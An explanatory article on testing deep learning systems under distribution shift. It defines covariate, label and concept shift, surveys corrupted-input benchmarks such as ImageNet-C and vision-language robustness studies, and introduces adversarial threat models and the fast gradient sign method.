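# Corrupted, Adversarial, Natural and Temporal Distribution Shifts in the Testing of Deep Learning Systems

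## What is a distribution shift, and what are the four kinds?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it processes in testing or use. "Distribution" here means how often each kind of input occurs with each correct answer. A deep learning system (one that runs on a neural network with many layers) learns its rule from examples rather than a programmer's instructions, so its accuracy depends on new inputs being like the old ones. New inputs often differ because camera lenses get dirty, a firm starts selling in another country, attackers look for weaknesses, or years pass. Testers therefore supplement the usual in-distribution (ID) test sets with out-of-distribution (OOD) sets, whose data come from a different source or process than the training data. They commonly sort these OOD sets into four kinds: corrupted, adversarial,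 natural and temporal.

### The limits of held-out data

Android malware detection is a clear example. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) collected just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. They labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus engines on the VirusTotal scanner flagged it, and benign if none did. They then trained four common detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year for testing.

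One of the four detectors, a plain neural network, reached an F1 score of 97.2 out of 100 on those held-out months. (F1 combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.) The same network scored 56.6 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.6 on apps from 2018 to 2025. Nearly all of the drop came from missed malware. The network missed 2.5% of malicious apps in the held-out months, 52% in 2016–17 and 64% after that, while its false alarm rate stayed between about 1% and 4%. These figures come from a benchmark, not a deployed detector, and are averaged over years that differed a great deal. The other three detectors, which are not neural networks, fell about as far, so the drop is not specific to one architecture.

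A better held-out set would not have given warning if it came from the same months. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the usual procedure. A model h has a true error rate on a distribution D, which is the probability that h(x) differs from y when the pair (x, y) comes from D. Nobody can compute this rate directly, so testers estimate it by drawing a finite sample from D, keeping it out of training, and counting the model's mistakes. Ten times as many apps from December 2013 would have made the estimate more exact, but only for that period.

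Even so, the test set normally comes from the same dataset as the training set, so the two share a distribution by default, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) observe in *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement*. According to *TESSERACT* (2024), a study of bias in malware evaluation, the best published scores of two well-known Android detectors, Drebin and DeepDrebin, came from random splits that ignore an app's date. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about Windows detectors in *EXE-Bench*. They scored 30 of these detectors separately on fresh data, on later data and under attack, and most of the deep networks did well only on the fresh data.

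Held-out scores can also rank models in the wrong order. *LaF* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two networks that identify animals in camera-trap photographs. The second network scored slightly higher than the first on the initial test data (76.60% against 75.74%) but much lower on shifted data (65.30% against 76.82%).

### What changes: covariate, label and concept shift

Let x be an input and y its correct class. P(x) is how often each input occurs, P(y) is how often each class occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each class is for a given input. A dataset is a sample from the joint distribution P(x, y), which equals P(y|x) times P(x), and also P(x|y) times P(y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and test, and names the special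 cases by which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of a smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a person with given smoking habits.

In label shift, called prior probability shift in older literature, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. Mohseni and colleagues describe a model trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken in summer and then used in winter. Pneumonia is more common in winter, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

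In concept shift, P(y|x) changes. For example, if antivirus firms began to count aggressive advertising software as malware, the same app would get a new label. Moreno-Torres and colleagues add the condition that P(x) stays fixed, to distinguish concept shift from cases where both P(x) and P(y|x) change. In 2012, they considered those cases impossible to solve.

Suppose x records only whether an app asks for permission to send text messages, and a detector flags every app that asks. Each row below describes 1,000 apps, using invented numbers to illustrate the differences.

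| | Apps that ask | Malicious apps | Malicious share of apps that ask | Malicious share of the rest | Detector's accuracy | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 | 200 | 80% | 5% | 92% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 500 | 80% | 5% | 86% | 4% |
| Label shift | 425 | 500 | 94% | 17% | 87.5% | 20% |
| Concept shift | 200 | 200 | 40% | 15% | 76% | 60% |

Under covariate shift, the detector is as accurate as before both on apps that ask for the permission and on apps that don't, but more apps now ask, and it misclassifies one in five of those. Under label shift, malware grows to half of all apps, while 80% of malicious apps and 5% of benign ones still ask for the permission, as in training. Under concept shift, the number of apps that ask and the number of malicious apps stay the same, but most malware writers have found a way to do without the permission.

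The covariate and label rows both contain 500 malicious apps, but they differ in which conditional probability stayed the same. That depends on how the data are generated. Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore associate covariate shift with problems where the input determines the class, such as card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They associate label shift with problems where the class produces the input, such as diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms.

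The kind of shift determines whether a tester can still use old labels. Under covariate shift, the tester can calculate the new accuracy without labelling any new apps. The detector was right on 80% of the apps that ask and 95% of the rest, and a count of unlabelled apps gives the new proportions, so the new accuracy is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95, or 86%. The general method weights each old example by P(x) in the test data divided by P(x) in the training data. Under label shift, the same arithmetic works with class frequencies if the tester knows the new ones, and 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 gives 87.5%. Under concept shift the method fails, because any average of 80% and 95% is higher than the true accuracy of 76%. Since P(x) has not changed, an unlabelled count would look normal, and the tester would need new labels to find the problem.

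Even under covariate shift, weighting works only if the training set includes examples of the inputs that need more weight. Moreno-Torres and colleagues warn of problems when some inputs had no chance of entering the training set. If a camera system's training set has no foggy images, there are none to give more weight to.

The same reasoning partly explains the Android detectors' decline. Label shift alone does not change the share of malware that a detector misses, which stays at 20% in the table. In the *LAMDA* data that share rose from 2.5% to 52% and then 64%, so a change in the amount of malware cannot be the main cause (though malware was scarcer in the samples for 2017 and for 2023 onwards, which probably lowered F1 as well). That leaves covariate shift, concept shift or a mixture, depending partly on what the detector records. With one feature per app, malware that moves to a new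 technique looks like concept shift, because the same x now goes with a different y. With more features, the same change might appear as covariate shift, with new inputs but an unchanged P(y|x). Haque and colleagues recorded 4,561 yes-or-no features per app, but no list of features is guaranteed to settle which kind of shift occurred.

### How testers make the data: the four kinds

The three definitions leave open where shifted data come from. Testers sort their test sets by exactly that.

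To create a corrupted shift, the tester degrades existing test inputs with a fixed procedure, such as adding noise, blur or typing errors. The procedure is chosen without regard to the model, so every model under test gets the same degraded inputs. It usually has a strength setting, called its severity. The best-known image corruptions, as Hu and colleagues describe them in *LaF*, come in 15 types with five severity levels each.

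An adversarial shift also starts from existing inputs, but the tester searches for changes, within a stated limit, that make the model fail. The limit is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker knows and how far it may change an input. For Windows malware, Ponte and colleagues measure the change by the number of bytes replaced or injected, and the attacks they use keep the program working. Without such a limit, the test would mean little, since an attacker could swap the malware for a harmless program and claim success.

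For a natural shift, the tester collects unmodified data from a different source, place or population than the training data. For a temporal shift, the tester also uses unmodified data, but collected at a different time, usually later.

The table gives an example of each kind of shift for three types of data. Most of the examples come from *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose suite covers images, text and Android apps.

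| Kind | Images | Text | Android apps | Deployment question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Driving-camera frames with added blur, noise or weather effects | Film reviews with typing errors | None in Zhang and colleagues | Does the system still work when its usual inputs arrive in poor condition? |
| Adversarial | Handwritten digits with small changes that a search found to mislead the model | Film reviews with words swapped until the model misjudges them | App features altered by the same search methods as for the digits | Can someone who wants an error cause one? |
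| Natural | Digits from a different collection | Customer reviews, for a model that learned from film reviews | Apps from the Drebin collection, for a model that learned from the AndroZoo archive | Will the system work for other people, places or suppliers? |
| Temporal | Street-view photographs taken at another time | New spam, for a filter built some years ago | Apps from 2018 and 2019, for a model that learned from 2017 | How long will the system last without retraining? |

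Zhang and colleagues have temporal sets only for Android. The street-view photographs come from a benchmark that Mohseni and colleagues list, and the ageing spam filter is an example from Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. The cell for corrupted apps is probably empty because flipping a few of an app's features at random has no real-world counterpart as obvious as blur in an image. A slightly blurred image still shows the same scene, but this type of detector receives an app as some 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99% of them "no".

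### Where the grouping comes from

Researchers working on dataset shift around the time of the 2009 volume classified shifts by their statistics and causes. Storkey's chapter has six headings: covariate shift, prior probability shift, sample selection bias, imbalanced data, domain shift (a change in how the inputs are measured) and source component shift (a change in the mix of contributing sources). It has no heading for corruption or attack, though another chapter covers an opponent who deletes features from the data.

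Research on image classification introduced a distinction between shifts based on how the data were made. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) called a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Corruptions and adversarial examples both counted as synthetic. They distinguished the two kinds of shift because they doubted that robustness to one carries over to the other.

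Research on software testing adopted the distinction between synthetic and natural shift. Hu and colleagues' *LaF* calls the two kinds artificial and natural. Its artificial shifts are mainly corruptions, and its natural shifts include new camera positions, new customers and new code repositories. Hu and colleagues' study of test selection, from the same year, uses the terms synthetic and natural, but divides synthetic shift into image transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness, and adversarial attacks. In practice this gives three types of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and Zhang and colleagues count them that way.

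Zhang and colleagues then listed temporal shift with the other three and added label shift as a fifth. They had reason to lengthen the list, because among 26 earlier papers on choosing test inputs, they found 11 that used adversarial data, eight that used corrupted data, two that used natural data and none that used label shift.

Terminology still varies. Mohseni and colleagues treat adversarial error as separate from distributional error, and they use "out-of-distribution" only for inputs that belong to none of the classes a model was trained to recognize, such as a letter from a foreign alphabet. Testing papers generally apply the term to any shifted input.

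### Origin and mathematics

The terms corrupted, adversarial, natural and temporal describe where test data come from, while covariate, label and concept describe how the data differ from the training data. The fifth item on the 2026 list is therefore a different type of category from the first four. Zhang and colleagues handle this by classifying all four kinds as covariate shift, which amounts to assuming that P(y|x) never changes.

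The assumption that a shift leaves the correct label unchanged is safe enough for a mildly blurred digit, since a blurred 7 is still a 7. It also holds for adversarial inputs if the threat model permits only changes that preserve the correct label. For data from another source or year, it is a guess that needs checking. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had already warned against confusing causes of shift, such as biased collection and a changed environment, with the shifts themselves. A change of time or place can alter P(x), P(y) or P(y|x), and a real-world adversary, such as a spammer, can introduce any kind of shift.

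The X-ray model and the malware detector both face a shift that is temporal in origin, but the shifts differ in what has changed. If pneumonia has only become more common, a developer who knows the new frequency can correct the X-ray model's probabilities without labelling any new films. The Android detectors missed half of the malware or more within a few years, and their developers could not learn what the new malware looks like by correcting for its frequency.

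## What do corrupted inputs test?

Corrupted test sets are the easiest of the four kinds to make, because the tester can degrade existing inputs and keep their labels. The tester can make as many degraded copies as computing resources allow. But every result depends on the tester's prior choices about which degradations to include, how strong to make them and how to combine the scores.

### How ImageNet-C is made

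Most later work follows the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and wrote 15 corruption functions in four families:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
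- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each function imitates something that happens to real pictures. For instance, impulse noise resembles the effect of bit errors, and zoom blur resembles the effect of a camera moving quickly towards an object. Each function has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of every image. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation, so that each image gets its own pattern of fog, for example. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with added noise also has a little compression damage.

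The tester runs a finished model on all 75 copies and compares its answers with the original labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because they wanted to measure how models cope with unfamiliar ones. (Web-scale models have probably met most of these effects in training anyway.)

ImageNet-C is meant to estimate a model's average accuracy on corrupted images. This is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, where f is the model, x is an image with label y, and c is a corruption drawn according to how often it occurs in the world. Adversarial testing measures the worst case instead of the average. Nobody has good figures for how often each corruption occurs, so ImageNet-C gives all 15 the same weight.

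Later versions changed the list of corruptions more than the method. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) describes one version with ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the originals, one that uses the three-dimensional layout of the scene to make effects such as fog more realistic, and one that applies corruptions in pairs. The original four families are still in use. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026) applied them to the images in ordinary question-answering benchmarks.

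### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. Fog often hides an object, while a change of brightness rarely does, so the hard corruptions would dominate a plain average of error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich correct for this by dividing by the errors of a reference model, for which they chose AlexNet, a network from 2012. For a corruption c, with E(s, c) as the error rate at severity s:

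CE(c) = [E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ the same sum for AlexNet

Mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet's mCE is 100% by definition, and lower is better. The table shows the calculation for two corruptions, using invented error rates.

| | Clean error | Error at severities 1 to 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
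| Fog, new model | 20% | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 300 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 40% | 62, 72, 80, 90, 96 | 400 |
| Brightness, new model | 20% | 22, 25, 29, 34, 40 | 150 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 40% | 42, 45, 49, 54, 60 | 250 |

CE is 300/400, or 75%, for fog and 150/250, or 60%, for brightness, so the mCE over these two is 67.5%. The new model is much more robust than AlexNet by this measure, but it also made half as many errors on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, relative CE, which subtracts each model's clean error at each severity before dividing. Relative CE is (300 − 100)/(400 − 200) for fog and (150 − 100)/(250 − 200) for brightness, both of which equal 100%. Corruption reduces the two models' accuracy by the same amount, so the new model's lead comes entirely from its higher accuracy on clean images.

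ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, had a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7, which means that its error rates on corrupted images averaged 76.7% of AlexNet's. Its error rate on clean images was 23.9%, or 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%, so its errors had fallen less on corrupted images than on clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that relative robustness had barely changed between the two generations of network. An mCE is therefore hard to interpret without the clean error.

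### Vision-language models under 133 settings

The most detailed recent test of this kind is *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026). It tests vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and answer in text. The benchmark applies 49 augmentations, or changes to the image. Of these, 42 come at low, mid and high severity, and the other seven, such as flipping the image or inverting its colours, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings in all.

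They ran 11 open-weight models from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma), with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their main averages exclude two "thinking" variants of Qwen models, which write out long reasoning before answering. They used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, where most answers depend on the image, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions that depend more on reasoning.

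On MMBench, low-severity glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Glass blur displaces pixels over short distances, as a frosted window does, and at this severity a person can still easily make out the picture. Darkening the image to a tenth of its brightness lowered scores by only 1.6 points in the paper's headline comparison. A breakdown in the same paper gives 4.0 points for the Qwen family, which is hard to reconcile with 1.6 overall but is still well below the drop from glass blur. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point. The largest drop for every model came from upsampling, which enlarges the image by interpolation. At its strongest setting, it lowered scores by 26 to 34 points.

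Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Their hypothesis, which fits the pattern, is that most of these models cut an image into small patches and process each as a unit, so changes that move or resample pixels disturb the patches more than changes in light or colour do.

A raw drop in accuracy is hard to compare across benchmarks, because a model can answer some questions without looking at the picture. Saxena and colleagues therefore ran every model with the image removed and defined two measures:

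Visual gain = clean accuracy − accuracy with no image

Relative corruption error (RCE) = drop in accuracy ÷ visual gain × 100%

Qwen3-VL-4B scored 88.4% on MMBench with clean images and about 40% without images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowered its score by 26.3 points, or 54.6% of that gain.

RCE becomes unreliable when the visual gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, the same model had a visual gain of only 7.1 points and a worst drop of 7.4, so its RCE was about 104%. Taken at face value, this means the model did worse with the damaged image than with no image. Its average RCE there was −6.8%, which would imply that corruption helped. With 532 questions and such a small denominator, a handful of answers could produce either result.

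A few of the settings can also break the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. Inverting the colours changes the answer to a question about a car's colour, and a horizontal flip changes the answer to a question about left and right, but the benchmark keeps the original answer key. Colour inversion lowered MMBench scores by 10.1 points and a vertical flip lowered them by 10.3, and some of these losses may come from models correctly describing the altered picture.

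### Does higher severity mean greater difficulty?

Testers use severity labels to compare levels of one corruption, and sometimes to compare different corruptions, though there is little support for the second use. In *VLM-RobustBench*, "low" glass blur means a blur width of 0.5 and "high" JPEG compression means a quality setting of 20, and there is no common scale on which the first is milder than the second. Low glass blur does more harm than high JPEG compression, which is important to know but mostly shows that the labels are not comparable across corruptions.

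Comparing severity levels within one corruption is more reasonable, but even then, higher severity doesn't always cause a larger loss of accuracy. Saxena and colleagues counted a violation whenever a model lost more accuracy at low severity than at mid, or more at mid than at high. They found violations in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The rank correlation between severity and accuracy loss was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

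These rates probably overstate the problem. About 80% of the low-severity results on MMBench were drops of no more than one point, or about nine questions. When a corruption does almost nothing at two levels, the order of the two results is nearly random, but a reversed order still counts as a violation. A different set of 869 questions could reverse many of these small differences. Saxena and colleagues argue that sampling plays no part because each image gets the same corruption every time, but this doesn't account for the choice of questions. Drops of more than ten points did become more common with severity, occurring in 2 of 378 cases at low severity, 9 at mid and 38 at high.

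Glass blur is an exception because it did less harm at higher severity. It lowered the Qwen family's scores by 7.0 points at low severity, 5.6 at mid and 4.1 at high, and the InternVL models show the same reversal. The settings may explain this, since the only parameter listed for the three levels is the width of the blur. If the pixels move equally far at each level, a wider blur would smooth over the scrambling, and the "high" level might be easier for a model that is sensitive to displaced pixels.

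Engineers who test car sensors under artificial rain have the same difficulty. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews a lidar experiment in which the number of laser points returned from a target fell as rainfall increased, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting, 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed this to the use of different nozzles at different settings, which changed the size and spread of the drops. The rainfall settings can also be inaccurate. At one German test site, settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced measured averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. Testers therefore have to measure the strength of the effect on the system separately from the severity setting.

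### Does the average describe the risk?

The table compares five of the models on MMBench. The second and fourth numerical columns are calculated from Saxena and colleagues' figures. Gemma-3-12B replaces AlexNet as the reference model for mCE.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Clean error (Gemma = 100) | mCE (Gemma = 100) | Average drop, 133 settings | Worst drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7 | 63 | 62.9 | 1.7 | 29.4 |
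| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4 | 79 | 77.5 | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4 | 79 | 78.2 | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3 | 93 | 98.3 | 3.5 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 32.1 |

For these models, mCE measures little beyond clean accuracy. Most of the 133 settings do little damage, so most errors under corruption are ones the models already make on clean inputs. Choosing a model by its mCE would usually mean choosing the one with the highest clean accuracy.

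The averages also don't show how large the worst failures are. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B have the same clean accuracy and nearly the same mCE, and their average drops differ by only 0.2 points, but their worst drops differ by 7.6 points. Molmo2-8B has a smaller average drop than InternVL3.5-4B but a larger worst drop.

An average over all 133 settings describes the risk only for a deployment that meets each of them equally often, and such a deployment is hard to imagine. An app that enlarges every photograph before passing it to the model always meets the same setting, so a forecast of a two-point drop would be wrong and 30 points may be nearer. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst case and a severe-failure rate, which is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-4B did so in 5 of the 133 settings and InternVL3.5-4B in 13. A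 tester who has logs from the deployed system could also weight each corruption by how often it occurs, which would follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition.

Measures of decline give different results from mCE. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) applied blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping to chemistry and mathematics questions, and scored models by how quickly their performance declined. High accuracy on clean inputs did not reliably predict a slow decline. Some decline is unavoidable, since no model can read a part of a diagram that the tester has cropped out.

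### Corrupted text

A tester corrupts text by picking a share of the words at random and damaging each one by a rule. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three rules in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*. Keyboard noise replaces one character with its neighbour on the keyboard ("reaspn" for "reason"), a swap exchanges two adjacent characters ("porblem" for "problem"), and the third inserts fillers such as "um". Severity is the share of words affected, which they set at 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%.

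They tested several language models on four benchmarks covering reading, common sense and arithmetic. With keyboard slips in 10% of words, the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, so its error rate doubled. With thinking mode on, its accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Fillers made almost no difference to the open-weight models, but the average accuracy of those models fell steadily with severity, from 74% on clean text to below 40% with 30% of words damaged. Accuracy fell more consistently with severity here than it did for images, probably because a higher level means more of exactly the same damage.

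Zhu and colleagues trace the damage to how language models read text. A model first splits text into tokens, which are familiar words or parts of words, and a mistyped word breaks into rare fragments. In a regression over 4,160 examples, this fragmentation was the strongest single predictor of a right answer turning wrong, even after they controlled for the prompt's extra length. A direct comparison on arithmetic questions gave less clear evidence. Accuracy was 64.2% with keyboard noise, 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length, and 68.2% with swapped letters, which caused as much fragmentation as keyboard noise.

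Corruption can also change the correct answers to arithmetic questions, where numbers account for most of the failures. If a swap turns 48 into 84, a model that correctly answers the new question is marked wrong. Unless the tester leaves digits uncorrupted, some of the measured drop in performance comes from this fault in the test.

*LANTERN* (2026) found that larger models were not necessarily more robust to typing errors in the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. Across the paper's various changes to questions, robustness depended on both the model and the dataset. Figures like those for GPT-5.4 therefore apply to a particular model on a particular set of questions.

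Rules based on an English keyboard also miss mistakes that people make in other scripts. Korean writing combines letters into syllable blocks. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that errors in single letters within a block consistently degrade two large models more than missing spaces do. Japanese writers type sounds that software converts into characters, so a wrong conversion can produce a correctly spelled but unintended word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most earlier studies focus on English.

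Software makes recognition errors when it converts scanned pages to text. A tester can imitate these errors by swapping characters that look alike, or produce them by running real scans through recognition software. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, running 570 difficult business documents through ten recognition systems and then having a language model answer questions from the resulting text. On pages where colour, underlining or crossing-out carries meaning, recognition scored 82.9%, but about 53% of the answers were correct. In one contract, a 90-day deadline had been crossed out and replaced with 60 days. The software transcribed both numbers but omitted the line through the 90, so the clause no longer made sense. On watermarked pages, recognition was slightly worse, at 80.5%, yet 90.2% of answers were correct because the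 surrounding text made up for the damaged characters. The number of wrong characters is therefore a poor measure of severity when a few marks can reverse the meaning of a clause.

### Synthetic and real bad weather

Testers simulate weather because they can't control it. *FogDrive* (2026) explains that real fog comes mixed with changes in light and traffic, that testers can record its density but not choose it, and that there is usually no clear picture of the same scene for comparison. The paper therefore provides a simulated driving dataset of about 133,000 frames, with the same scenes in clear air and at several densities of fog. Comparing these versions isolates the effect of fog, but it doesn't show whether simulated fog affects a model in the way real fog does.

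Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs in good conditions. These models assign every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road or pedestrian. The researchers measured each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models.

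| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Their conclusion from the first row, that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and researchers need not photograph real bad weather, seems too strong. A correlation of 0.759 means the synthetic average accounts for about 58% of the variation between models on the real images. Better models also tend to do better on every test, which would produce some correlation even if the synthetic images looked nothing like real conditions. The frost result also suggests this, since pasting a picture of frost over a street scene predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. And a correlation concerns only which models do better than others, so it can be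 high even when scores fall by five points on one test and 30 on the other.

Experiments that use synthetic weather for training suggest a similar gap. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that detectors trained only on synthetic fog did not convincingly outperform detectors trained on clear weather when tested on real fog. If the simulation had captured what makes real fog difficult, training on it should have helped more.

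Newer generators try to make the effects more realistic. The method in *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) links streaks, fog and puddles to one setting for rain intensity, because rain also wets the road and makes the air hazier. More powerful image editors can also change the content of the scene, a risk that adding noise does not carry. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) sorted failed edits by cause. Of the failed fog edits, 88.3% failed only because they looked artificial. About 28% of the failed snow edits changed the content of the scene, whether or not they also looked unrealistic. If an edit removes a pedestrian, the original label is wrong, so the test can no longer save labelling work by reusing it.

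### Clear images, wrong answers

All of these image corruptions make the evidence harder to see. A model may also fail on a clear image by using the wrong part of it. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested this by adding true but irrelevant content to 506 images without changing the correct answers. They compared models trained to reason at length with their base models.

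Base models and their reasoning versions were almost equally robust to ordinary noise, blur and weather effects. When both versions answered correctly on a clean image, they were either both right or both wrong on the corrupted one 91% of the time. Distracting content lowered the base model Qwen2.5-VL's score by 6.3 points, but it lowered the score of OpenVLThinker, a reasoning model built on it, by 12.8, even though OpenVLThinker had the higher clean score. Tests using only corruptions would have shown these two models to be about equally robust.

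A good corruption score is therefore evidence of average accuracy under the listed degradations, at the listed strengths and with the weights the tester chose. The test can catch a model that fails in mild blur, or a preprocessing step that ruins its accuracy. But the score is weak evidence of accuracy in real fog or darkness, and it gives no bound on the accuracy lost to an unlisted change, including one an attacker has searched for.

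## What do adversarial inputs test?

An adversarial test replaces the fixed list of degradations with a search aimed at one particular model, so the score depends on how good the search was as well as on the model. (ImageNet-A, a set of unmodified photographs that a model got wrong, is also called adversarial, but nobody altered its images.)

### Threat models and robust accuracy

Before searching for adversarial inputs, the tester has to state what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, perhaps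 a limited number of times.

The result of an adversarial test also depends on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method before the defender trains the model, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. In standard tests, the attacker moves last, because the search for adversarial inputs runs against the finished model.

For images, the tester usually limits the attacker by distance. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define the permitted set for an image x as every valid image z with

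d(x, z) ≤ ε

The most common choice for d is the L∞ distance, the largest change to any pixel value. If ε is 8/255, each red, green and blue value may change by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale, or about 3%, and all may change at once. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it on a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual L2 limit is 0.5. Changing every value in such an image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, so the two usual limits are not equally strict.

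Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly for every z in the permitted set. An input that the model gets wrong without any change counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, most with 17 permitted settings, so nobody can check every z. Testers instead search for a z that causes an error and count the input as robust if they don't find one. The reported figure is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and further searching can only lower it.

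### A single step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the model's loss, which grows as the model becomes more wrong about the correct class y, and θ stands for its weights. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1, and multiplying by ε moves every pixel value to its limit in the direction that increases the loss.

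A linear model shows why this works so much better than noise. Suppose a model multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. One photograph of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but they all push the same way:

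8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

The score falls to −0.46, and the model no longer answers "cat".

Now suppose the changes are the same size but their signs are random. Most of them cancel out, and the typical change in the score (its standard deviation) grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

In nearly every draw, the score stays between 0.45 and 0.55. The attack moves the score about 55 times as far as the noise does. Random changes would need to be about 443 steps each to have the same typical effect, but the scale has only 255. The ratio between the attack's effect and the noise's is the square root of the number of inputs, so for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is about 388.

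*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives evidence against treating real networks as linear. An image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the tested networks, which were more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The linear argument shows how tiny coordinated changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why networks fail.

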